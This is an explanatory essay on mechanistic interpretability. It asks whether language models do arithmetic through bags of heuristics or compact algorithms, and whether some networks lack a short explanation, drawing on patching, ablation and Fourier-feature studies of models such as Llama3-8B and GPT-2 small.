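# Bags of heuristics in neural networks, and whether some networks have no short explanation

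## Heuristics, algorithms and the length of an explanation

A neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Engineers choose its general layout, and training then adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside it (its weights) until its outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the procedure that the weights end up carrying out, and for most networks nobody knows what it is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the insides of trained networks and try to restate this procedure as steps that a person can follow.

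Researchers studying how a network does a task would most like to find a compact algorithm, a short procedure that gives the right answer on every input. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for one in language models doing arithmetic and instead found a bag of heuristics. This is a collection of many simple rules, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and slightly changes the output, and none of which could do the arithmetic alone.

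Findings like this one raise the possibility that some networks have no short explanation, so that any adequate account of what they do would be nearly as long as the network itself. Such a network would be explanatorily irreducible. It would also be hard to vouch for, since an inspector gains little from an explanation that long. But whether a network works by many rules is a separate question from whether it has a short explanation.

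### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and scores every candidate for the next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in some models, a whole number such as 162. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, the transformer. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in the lists. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the running total to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

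A layer has two main components, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from one place in the text to another. Given "94 + 68 =", the model must produce its answer at the equals sign, so attention has to bring the 94 and the 68 there. The MLP then works on the list at each position separately. It consists of neurons, thousands of them in a large model. Each neuron is a single number, which the MLP computes by taking a weighted sum of the entries in the list and passing the result through a fixed curve. If the number is large, the neuron is active, and the MLP adds that neuron's fixed pattern to the list in proportion to the activity. Ferrando and colleagues therefore treat the incoming weights as a pattern detector and the outgoing weights as what the detector triggers. This resembles a heuristic, "if the input looks like this, push the output that way",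 though many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, so a neuron doesn't necessarily correspond to a single rule.

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit. Raising a token's logit by one multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Because every component adds to the list, a logit is, apart from a rescaling step, the sum of what each attention head and each neuron contributed. A "vote" for 162 is an amount that a component adds to the logit of 162.

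### Finding out which parts matter

Suppose a neuron is active whenever the correct sum lies between 150 and 180. It may help produce the answer, or it may be active without contributing to it. Researchers test which is true by intervening on the model and observing the effect.

The blunt way is ablation, which means running the model with the component switched off, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing that output with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mildly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

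Activation patching is more targeted. In their example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves each component's output. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces one component's output with the one saved from the Louvre run. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Components that handle English grammar, or landmarks in general, compute much the same thing in both runs, so swapping their outputs changes little. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. For arithmetic, the researcher can use a pair of prompts such as "94 + 68 =" and "21 + 17 =".

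What a swap tests depends on its direction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes putting a value from a clean run into a corrupted run to see how much performance returns. This tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one has no effect, and an experimenter who corrupts them only one at a time may wrongly dismiss both. Real models contain such backups, which made up for about 70% of the loss in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. A mechanism with many overlapping rules is hard to study for the same reason, because when one rule is removed, the others may still produce the answer.

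The components that remain after this selection form a circuit, the subset of the network that carries out a given task. Researchers usually check a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring its faithfulness, the share of the full network's performance that the circuit retains.

### Three ways to add two numbers

One way to add two whole numbers below 1,000 is to store the answer for each of the million ordered pairs and look it up. The largest sum is 1,998, so each answer takes 11 bits (yes-or-no choices), and the whole table takes 11 million. The table contains no rule for addition. If someone deletes the entry for 94 + 68, the other 999,999 entries are unaffected, but the look-up procedure can't use them to work out the missing answer.

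The addition method taught in school is a compact algorithm that works column by column. To add 94 and 68, you add 4 and 8 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1, then add 9, 6 and the carried 1 to get 16, so the answer is 162. The whole procedure fits in a few lines of code, perhaps two thousand bits, and works on numbers of any length.

Or one can use rough rules and let them vote. On 94 + 68, four rules might fire:

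- Judging by the size of the two numbers, the sum is at least 150 and below 180. (The range is borrowed from a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found.)
- Both numbers are even, so the sum is even.
- The numbers leave remainders of 4 and 3 on division by 5, so the sum leaves 2.
- They leave remainders of 1 and 2 on division by 3, so the sum divides by 3.

Each rule adds one point to every candidate that fits it. No rule comes close to identifying the answer alone. The range rule leaves thirty candidates, and the parity rule leaves half of all numbers. These are the scores for the winner and a few of the runners-up.

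| Candidate | 150 to 179 | Even | Remainder 2 (by 5) | Divides by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 177 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 152 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 192 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The right answer wins by a single point. The order in which the rules fire doesn't matter, because the points add up to the same total. If the parity rule fails to fire on this pair, 162 and 177 tie at three points each, and some slight imbalance elsewhere in the network will decide between them. The range rule is also less reliable near 150 or 180, where a rough estimate of the sum isn't enough to tell which side of the boundary it falls on.

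### Description length

To compare explanations by length one needs a ruler. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. If the language is a general-purpose programming language, and one takes the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts, the length of that program is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with two strings of 10,000 binary digits, one repetitive and one from tosses of a fair coin:

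```
String A:   000100010001 ... 000100010001
Program:    repeat 2,500 times: print "0001"
Length:     32 characters

String B:   011101001101 ... 000101100010
Program:    print "011101001101 ... 000101100010"
Length:     all 10,000 digits, plus the print command
```

String A is highly compressible, meaning that a program much shorter than the string can output it. Almost certainly, no such program exists for string B. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, so it matters little for long strings.

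A string can look random and still have a short description, as the digits of π do: a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. No general method finds the shortest program for every object, so the length of any program found is only an upper limit on the shortest possible length. For example, the addition table takes 11 million bits to write out, but the school method, run on each pair in turn, regenerates it from about two thousand bits.

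### Many rules, short explanation

The mechanism claim, that a network does its task by means of many heuristics, is separate from the length claim, that the network has no adequate explanation much shorter than itself. The two are easy to confuse because a long list of rules looks like a long explanation.

The voting scheme is a bag of heuristics by any reasonable definition, yet it has a short explanation. It needs 77 rules to cover every sum up to 1,998, but one sentence describes them all: there is a rule for each window of thirty numbers starting at a multiple of 30 (67 rules), and a rule for each possible remainder on division by 2, 3 and 5 (10 rules). If the rules fire as they should, the scheme also never errs, because two different numbers that agree on all three remainders differ by a multiple of 30 and so cannot share a window.

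The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives a similar example with logic gates in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It describes a circuit with eight on-off inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 settings of them. The circuit's lower half computes the exact negation of its upper half, and the last gate outputs TRUE if at least one of the two is true, though gate by gate the circuit looks like a jumble. By ARC's count, pointing out that pattern takes 23 bits, compared with 256 with no explanation.

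Some bags of heuristics are less regular. If the windows had irregular widths, the votes had unrelated sizes, and a third of the rules had exceptions left over from accidents of training, an explanation might have to list the rules one at a time. Researchers who find many rules in a network need further work to determine which kind of bag they have found.

A network can lack a short explanation even if it contains no heuristics. A network that has memorised a million coin tosses contains no useful rules, yet no one can describe its behaviour in much less than a million bits. In cases like this, ARC accepts the look-up table as a good enough explanation if nothing better exists.

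### What an explanation has to predict

In one sense, every network already has an explanation, which is the complete step-by-step record of what it computes on a given input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. It is accurate, but it is no shorter than the computation. Whether a much shorter explanation would be enough is an open question, and the answer depends on what counts as enough.

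In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The cases where the behaviour goes wrong matter most for safety, and Sharkey and colleagues add that a good explanation should help to identify and explain them.

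A short explanation does not necessarily meet this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the document inside it, but it does not obviously help anyone understand the document. They also distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps match the network's own. The school method and the 77 rules agree on all million pairs, so outputs alone cannot separate them, but they make different errors when a step fails. A pupil who forgets the carry in 94 + 68 gets 152, while the voting scheme's answer shifts towards 177 if its parity rule doesn't fire.

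This is why a compact algorithm for a task is not yet an explanation of a network that performs the task with errors. Suppose a network adds correctly on 95% of pairs. The school method describes addition perfectly but gives the wrong prediction for the network's answer on the other 50,000. Grünwald's tutorial describes a standard way to count both the rule and its exceptions, the two-part code L(H) + L(D|H), which is the length of a hypothesis H plus the length of the data D once H is given. His example is a table of how long objects take to fall from various heights, which can be written as the law of falling bodies, the heights, and the small deviations from the law. For the network, the law is the school method, at about two thousand bits, and the deviations are the 50,000 errors. A plain list of these needs 20 bits to name each pair and 11 to give the wrong answer, or 1.55 million bits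 in all. A better code would shorten the list, but the errors would still take up nearly the whole explanation. The length of the explanation therefore depends almost entirely on whether the errors have a pattern. If they all occurred where the sum is at the edge of a window, one more sentence might cover them.

Real circuits show the same gap. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, reads a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and must pick Mary over John. With everything outside the circuit set to its average, four circuits found by different methods made the same choice as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. One of them, which earlier researchers had worked out by hand,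 had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. A procedure that always picked the right name would have reproduced none, so this circuit seems closer to a description of the task than of GPT-2.

Part of this could be an artefact, because models tend to err where two answers score almost equally, and any small disturbance then flips the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers whose scores were just as close. The gap shrank on several other tasks but persisted for every circuit on this one. The gap is not universal, though. On a task about completing programmers' documentation, one circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and only 65.6% of the correct answers.

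To account for the missing errors, their follow-up lengthened the explanation, starting from the hand-made circuit of 26 attention heads and searching for omitted heads to restore. It made 63 additions, each a particular head at a particular position in the sentence. On fresh prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and lost 0.41 percentage points of agreement on the correct answers. All 63 additions went towards explaining mistakes that the model made on fewer than one prompt in a hundred.

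## Rules found inside language models that do arithmetic

A language model's training text contains many worked sums, so the model could memorise the answers or learn a general method. To find out which, Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Most of their detailed results concern Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion weights and got 95% of their problems right.

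Every prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. Llama3-8B reads and writes each whole number below 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the entire answer in one step. The researchers used 100 prompts per operator (+, −, × and ÷) to find the circuit and kept another 100 per operator for testing. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

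### Finding the circuit

Their running example is "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. They patched one component at a time, replacing its output with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. The component's score is the average of two relative changes: the rise in the probability of 38, as a fraction of its value before the patch, and the fall in the probability of 158, as a fraction of its value after the patch. A patch that doubles the probability of 38 and halves the probability of 158 scores 1.

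The MLPs mattered more than attention. The first MLP acted at the two numbers and the operator, and the MLPs in the middle and late layers acted at the equals sign. Very few attention heads mattered. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

The researchers then measured the circuit's faithfulness, using averages for the ablation:

```
F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))
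```

Here NL is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. M is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every component's output replaced by its average, and c is the model with only the circuit working. NL is 1 for M because the model answers these prompts correctly. The result averaged 0.96 over the four operators and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

The 96% measures faithfulness, not the share of answers the circuit gets right. Suppose NL is 0.5 with everything averaged out and 0.98 with the circuit working. Faithfulness is then 0.48/0.5, or 0.96, but the model still gives a wrong answer, because some other token has a higher logit than the right one. Nikankin and colleagues call NL a proxy for accuracy, and it is a reasonable one, but a high value doesn't guarantee that the circuit gets the answer right.

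To find where the answer first appears, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict it from the model's activations at each layer and each position in the prompt. The classifiers succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The circuit contains only MLPs in those layers, so the MLPs must produce the answer.

The researchers then patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time and found that a small number had large effects. Faithfulness was still high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. Roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons were unique to it, so the researchers treated the four operators as having separate circuits from then on.

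### One subtraction, step by step

These parts let us trace "226 − 68 =" through Llama3-8B. The first MLP processes each number separately and adds facts about it. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68.

Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, one from the first number, one from the minus sign and one from the second number. To check that each head copies information only about the token it copies from, Nikankin and colleagues stopped earlier tokens from influencing that position, and performance did not change. The model therefore first combines the two numbers at the equals sign.

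From layer 16 on, neurons there respond to the information they receive about the operands. A neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights raise the logits of the numbers in that range, including 158. The researchers call this a direct heuristic because it responds to the two operands together and promotes answers that fit them. Many other direct heuristics also raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together these increases make it the highest.

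Other neurons respond to only one operand, for example to 226 being even. This alone doesn't narrow down the answer, since an even number minus an unknown number can be anything. The outgoing weights of such neurons often promote no sensible set of answers. In the addition circuit, one neuron in layer 16 responds to small operands, and the numbers it promotes most strongly include 922, 169 and 322. These neurons implement indirect heuristics, which the researchers think supply features for later neurons to use. If so, the word "bag" suits the direct heuristics better, because an indirect heuristic has to act before the neurons that depend on it, which gives the mechanism some order.

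### Sorting neurons into types

To see what each neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activity as a heat map, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. The maps showed stripes, bands and grids. The researchers inspected these patterns by eye and defined five types of heuristic from them.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Result of an addition between 240 and 270 |
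| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Result of a subtraction divides by 8 |
| Pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Result of an addition has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | In subtraction, promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Result is 4, 5 or 7 |

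A program then matched neurons to types. If a rule covers, say, 5,000 of the possible prompts, the program takes the 5,000 prompts on which the neuron is most active and checks how many of them the rule covers. (For direct heuristics, it first multiplies the activity by the amount the neuron adds to the right answer's logit.) If the rule covers at least 60% of them, the neuron gets that rule's label. A neuron can get several labels. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91% got at least one.

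The strength of the 91% figure as evidence depends on the rules involved, because an overlap of 0.6 is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. A neuron with no pattern would overlap with any rule about as often as the rule applies. "The first operand is even" applies to half of all prompts, so such a neuron would score about 0.5. "The first operand leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 13" applies to only one prompt in thirteen, so an overlap of 0.6 with that rule is a close match. Even when a neuron counts as matching a rule, up to 40% of its strongest prompts can fall outside the rule.

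The list of candidates is also long. The modulo type alone allows 83 remainders for each operand and for the result, and the ranges come in several overlapping lengths. A correct label can still describe a neuron only roughly. One addition neuron matched "240 to 270", "250 to 300" and "tens digit 5", while the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259. The neuron behind the "divides by 8" example most strongly promotes ten numbers, including 192, 384 and 288, that are all multiples of 16.

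Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what the neurons do, so they chose the 0.6 cutoff by weighing false matches against missed ones, both estimated by hand. The 91% figure shows that most of these neurons resemble something on the list, but it is weaker evidence that the list captures what they do.

### Removing the rules

The labels could fit well and still be irrelevant to how the model gets its answers, so the researchers tested them with two ablation experiments.

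The first experiment removed one heuristic at a time by setting all the neurons with that label to zero. Each heuristic was tested on 100 prompts where it applies and 100 where it doesn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. Accuracy on the prompts where the heuristic applies fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. On the other prompts, it usually fell by less.

So about two-thirds of the answers stayed the same after the loss of a rule that should have helped produce them. The researchers give two plausible reasons. Some heuristics fail to fire on prompts they should cover, and each prompt triggers several unrelated heuristics that can stand in for one another.

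The second experiment simultaneously removed many rules that applied to the prompt. For "226 − 68 =", it would remove neurons with labels such as "first operand even" and "result between 150 and 180", starting with those that fit their labels best. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels didn't apply to the prompt. The difference appeared in all four models and was largest in the two Llama models.

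The best evidence in the study is that the researchers could predict well which neurons the model needed for a given prompt, using only the labels and the prompt. Although the matching rule is loose, the labels must correspond to something real in the model.

### Errors, and the course of training

To find out why the model sometimes gets sums wrong, the researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more heuristic neurons associated with them on average, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors, at least for these prompts. The difference was in the neurons' combined effect, which added slightly more to the correct answer's logit on the prompts that the model got right.

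The slight difference between the averages of two small groups doesn't identify which prompts will fail. The researchers also built the circuit from correct answers alone, so it may miss most of the model's mistakes, as the name-picking circuits of GPT-2 small did. Such a gap would not be reflected in its faithfulness score, which is measured only on prompts the model gets right.

The researchers also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, from step 23,000, the first snapshot the researchers considered good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually over this period. At each snapshot, the neurons that would keep their labels to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 of a prompt's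 own heuristic neurons from each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every snapshot, with no sign of an older method that could take over.

Pythia-6.9B is a poor subject for this question, though, because it never learned to add or subtract reliably. At the end of training it got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. A model that did learn to add and subtract might have a different history.

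### From many rules to no algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine many memorised rules, a mechanism somewhere between robust algorithms and memorisation. On their project page, they add that the results across training make another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

A neuron that covers thousands of operand pairs is not storing one answer, which is evidence against memorisation of whole sums. The model also doesn't seem to finish the calculation early and then only output the result, because the classifiers could not read the answer before layer 16. The answer may still have been there earlier, in a form that such simple classifiers miss.

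An algorithm that runs on these same neurons is much harder to rule out. Removing the neurons would ruin the answers whether they implement a bag of heuristics or the steps of a procedure. The variety of the neurons' labels, which look like unrelated rules, is supposed to distinguish the two, but a label describes only when a neuron is active, not what makes it active. A neuron that responds when a difference is roughly 150 to 180, as with 226 − 68, needs little more than the sizes of the two numbers. One that responds when a difference is divisible by 8 needs the numbers in some form suited to remainders. If one such form serves all the remainder rules, they have a common source, and a description of that source might replace a long list of rules. One candidate is a set of wave-like signals known as Fourier features, which the researchers regard as only part of a larger mechanism.

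The researchers acknowledge that they defined the heuristics in terms that humans recognise, and they would like a method without that bias. They also point out that the unclassified neurons might implement kinds of heuristics that they failed to recognise. That is possible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a neuron that fits none of the listed heuristics might still belong to the bag and so isn't clear evidence against it.

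They also concede that a model might well do something else if it read each digit separately. The school method works digit by digit, but these models receive a number like 226 as a single token.

However, even models that read each number whole may process its digits separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo 2 7B whose activity depends on the digits in one position. They then swapped those neurons' activity between prompts. If the units have their own circuit, giving the units neurons on "347 + 231 =" (578) the activity they have on "261 + 512 =" (773) should change the answer to 573. In Llama3-8B, swaps of this kind produced exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the rates ranged from 15% to 33.5%.

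Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may partly be fragments of these digit circuits. "Result between 900 and 999" means that the hundreds digit is 9, and "result is even" depends only on the units digit. In a small sample of Llama3-8B's neurons, they found that a neuron's type of heuristic usually matched the digit circuit it belonged to. If this held generally, much of the bag of heuristics would reduce to three circuits, one for each digit, and a short statement of what each does.

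Some rules can't be broken down into separate rules about single digits. Whether a number is divisible by 8 depends on its last three digits together, and whether it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 13 depends on all its digits. The digit circuits are also large. On average, they include about 60% of the neurons in each relevant layer of Llama3-8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues kept.

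The digit account does not explain carrying. The main experiments used only sums without a carry. When Baeumel and colleagues moved units-digit activity from "347 + 415 =", where 7 + 5 carries a 1, into "347 + 231 =", the answer tended towards 572 more than 582, so the new units digit transferred mostly without the carry. They infer that a separate mechanism handles carries, but they have not found it. The digit circuits are therefore at most part of an algorithm, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

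### Steering the answer

Deleting neurons shows whether a model needs them, but using a rule to make the model give a particular wrong answer is a more demanding test of that rule. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried this on addition in Llama3-8B. They began with the 320 neurons that had the largest patching effects across layers 16 to 31. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at about 92%.

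They then tried to sort the 320 neurons by the 0.6 rule, using a shorter list of heuristics that covered only the units, tens and hundreds digits of the result. Only 66 neurons, about a fifth, got a label. The 91% came from a much longer list and a different selection of neurons, so the two results don't contradict each other. The difference does show how much the share of neurons counted as explained depends on which heuristics the researchers list.

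Du and colleagues had more success when they analyzed the neurons together. A simple linear classifier using the activity of all 320 could identify the result's digits with over 90% accuracy, which suggests that neurons without a label also carry information about the digits. They then used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change the answer to "120 + 16 =" from 136 to 137, they set the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their usual activity on sums that end in 7. Such changes worked 81.4% of the time for the units digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit, the success rate was only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. The success rate for the units digit was lower in two other models, at about 49% in Llama3.2-3B and 42% in Llama3-70B.

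These results support the view that the heuristics cause the model's answers, since an intervention based on a rule usually produced the error that the rule predicts. They fit less well with the idea that the rules are unrelated. If each final digit had its own independent rule, changing a 0 into a 4 should be about as easy as changing it into a 2, but the first worked 29.9% of the time and the second 95.2%. Du and colleagues noticed that changes between distant digits often failed, and they suspect that the model arranges numbers along a helix. The effect isn't uniform, since a change to 7 worked at least 83% of the time from any starting digit, but it hints that the rules share some structure.

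### Symbols, words and code

A bag of rules might also work for only one way of writing a problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that Llama3-8B gets 75.4% of multiplications right when they are written as symbols, 96.9% as Python code and 65.3% as word problems. They asked whether the model uses different neurons for each format or uses the same neurons less effectively in some formats.

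In Llama3-8B and two smaller Llama models, they found the most important neurons for each of the three formats and kept those that appeared on all three lists. The overlap was greatest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and shrank as they added lower-ranked ones. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the late MLPs preserved almost all performance. Performance fell rapidly when they removed the shared neurons, but not when they removed random ones.

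Naganna and colleagues next took problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that failures mostly come from the state of a shared circuit, and that the model doesn't have a separate circuit for each format.

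That reading is fair, but the copying experiment shows less about rules than the 97% might suggest. The researchers copied activity from a successful run on the same two numbers, so it already favoured the right answer. The experiment shows that these neurons carry the answer in every format, but not that the same rules produce it each time.

The labels give more direct but mixed evidence on that. Nearly all the shared neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication got a label in every format. But averaged over the four operators, only 30.6% had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, with addition at 53.9% and multiplication at 20.1%. An exact match is a strict test, since a neuron can have several labels and a single difference rules it out. A milder measure of agreement between pairs of formats averaged 0.75 out of 1. So the neurons' roles are similar across formats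 but not fixed. For example, a neuron labelled as detecting results between 150 and 180 may fit that description when a subtraction is written in symbols, but only partly fit it when the same subtraction appears in a story about apples.

### Newer models

None of these follow-ups repeated the full sorting of neurons on models outside the Llama 3 family. The closest work on newer models is *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), which traced connections between components in five models, including three from the Qwen3 series. It found similar circuits for solving "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different ones when the model only had to spell the expression out. This agrees with the finding that arithmetic neurons serve several formats, but the paper locates the circuits without describing the rules inside them.

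Some newer models also write their answers one digit at a time, a case that Nikankin and colleagues set aside. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Gemma4-12B. Just before it writes the first digit of a two-digit answer, the model already holds information about the second. When the researchers altered that information, the first digit stayed the same and the second changed to the intended one in 77.6% of cases. Fourier features account for much less of the model's numerical state than in Llama3.1-8B (23% of the effect on answers, against 84%). An explanation of Llama's arithmetic may therefore not fully apply to newer models like Gemma.

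### Whether another search would find the same circuit

All of this work starts by ranking components by their effect and keeping the top ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much this selection depends on the choices behind it in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They ran the search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for three language tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and repeated it on 100 random resamplings of the same prompts.

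Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Changing the search procedure could alter the circuit more. On one task, changing two settings reduced a circuit of 28 connections to one of 10, and the figures imply that the two circuits shared only 3. Some of the instability comes from fast approximations to patching, which most of these searches used. But even when the team measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's importance varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often near half the mean.

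They did not test arithmetic or single neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues patched each neuron exactly, so the numbers don't apply to the arithmetic neurons. The same worry still applies, because Nikankin and colleagues also chose the 3,200 neurons for each operator by averaging effects over a limited set of prompts and then applying a cut-off. A different hundred prompts would probably add some neurons near the cut-off and remove others.

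This instability isn't very damaging to the claim that the model works by many overlapping rules. Overlapping rules would make the list of neurons unstable, since many different selections from the bag could work. It is a bigger problem for presenting one particular list as the explanation of how the model subtracts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. For arithmetic, one could apply that test both to the neurons and to the proportions of each type of rule, which might stay the same even if the neurons change.

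## Compact algorithms in small networks, and signs of them in language models

Researchers hope to find compact algorithms inside language models in large part because they found one in a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap round after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Seven hours after 8 o'clock, for example, is 3 o'clock. The transformers added numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping round to 0 at 113.

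The main network has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. It reads two numbers and an equals sign and scores the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. A table of the training pairs couldn't have answered the others, so the researchers tried to work out the network's method from its weights.

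### Addition by rotation

The network treats each number as an angle. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. They add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. Wrapping past 12 needs no separate step, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

What the network actually stores is the position of the hand's tip: its height above the centre (the cosine of the angle) and its distance to the right (the sine). Two identities from school trigonometry turn the positions for a and b into the position for their sum:

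```
cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 8 and 7 o'clock:
cos = (−0.500)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.500) = 0
sin = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.500)(−0.500) = 1
```

A hand with height 0 and distance 1 to the right points at 3. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

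The correct answer's lead is small, and on a clock with 113 hours it would be far smaller, with the neighbours scoring about 0.998. The network widens the lead by running several clocks at different speeds and adding their scores. For example, a hand that moves 150° per hour instead of 30° also gives 3 the top score for 8 + 7, but it ranks the other candidates differently.

| Candidate | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
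|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 8 and 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network uses five speeds. Adding one to a number turns the hand by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the speed. If all five speeds counted equally, the right answer would score 5, and the numbers just above and below it would each score about −2.

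This algorithm also ends in a vote, as the scheme for 94 + 68 does. It is compact because one formula produces every vote and five whole numbers set the speeds. By comparison, a table of all the answers would take about 89,000 bits.

### How well the method describes the network

The main tool for finding such a method is the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of values as a sum of regular waves. Almost any list needs many waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the network's representation of the numbers 0 to 112, all but six waves were negligible, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a formula with just one of these frequencies. The predicted scores, cos(w(a + b − c)) for the five frequencies w, accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

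They then tested the account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70%. When they replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

The improvement is good evidence that the network uses these five frequencies to compute its answers, but it also means that the cleaned-up version differs from the network. Something outside the five frequencies makes the answers slightly worse, and the explanation leaves it out. This omission hardly matters for a network that makes almost no mistakes, but it would matter more for one that gets 5% of its sums wrong.

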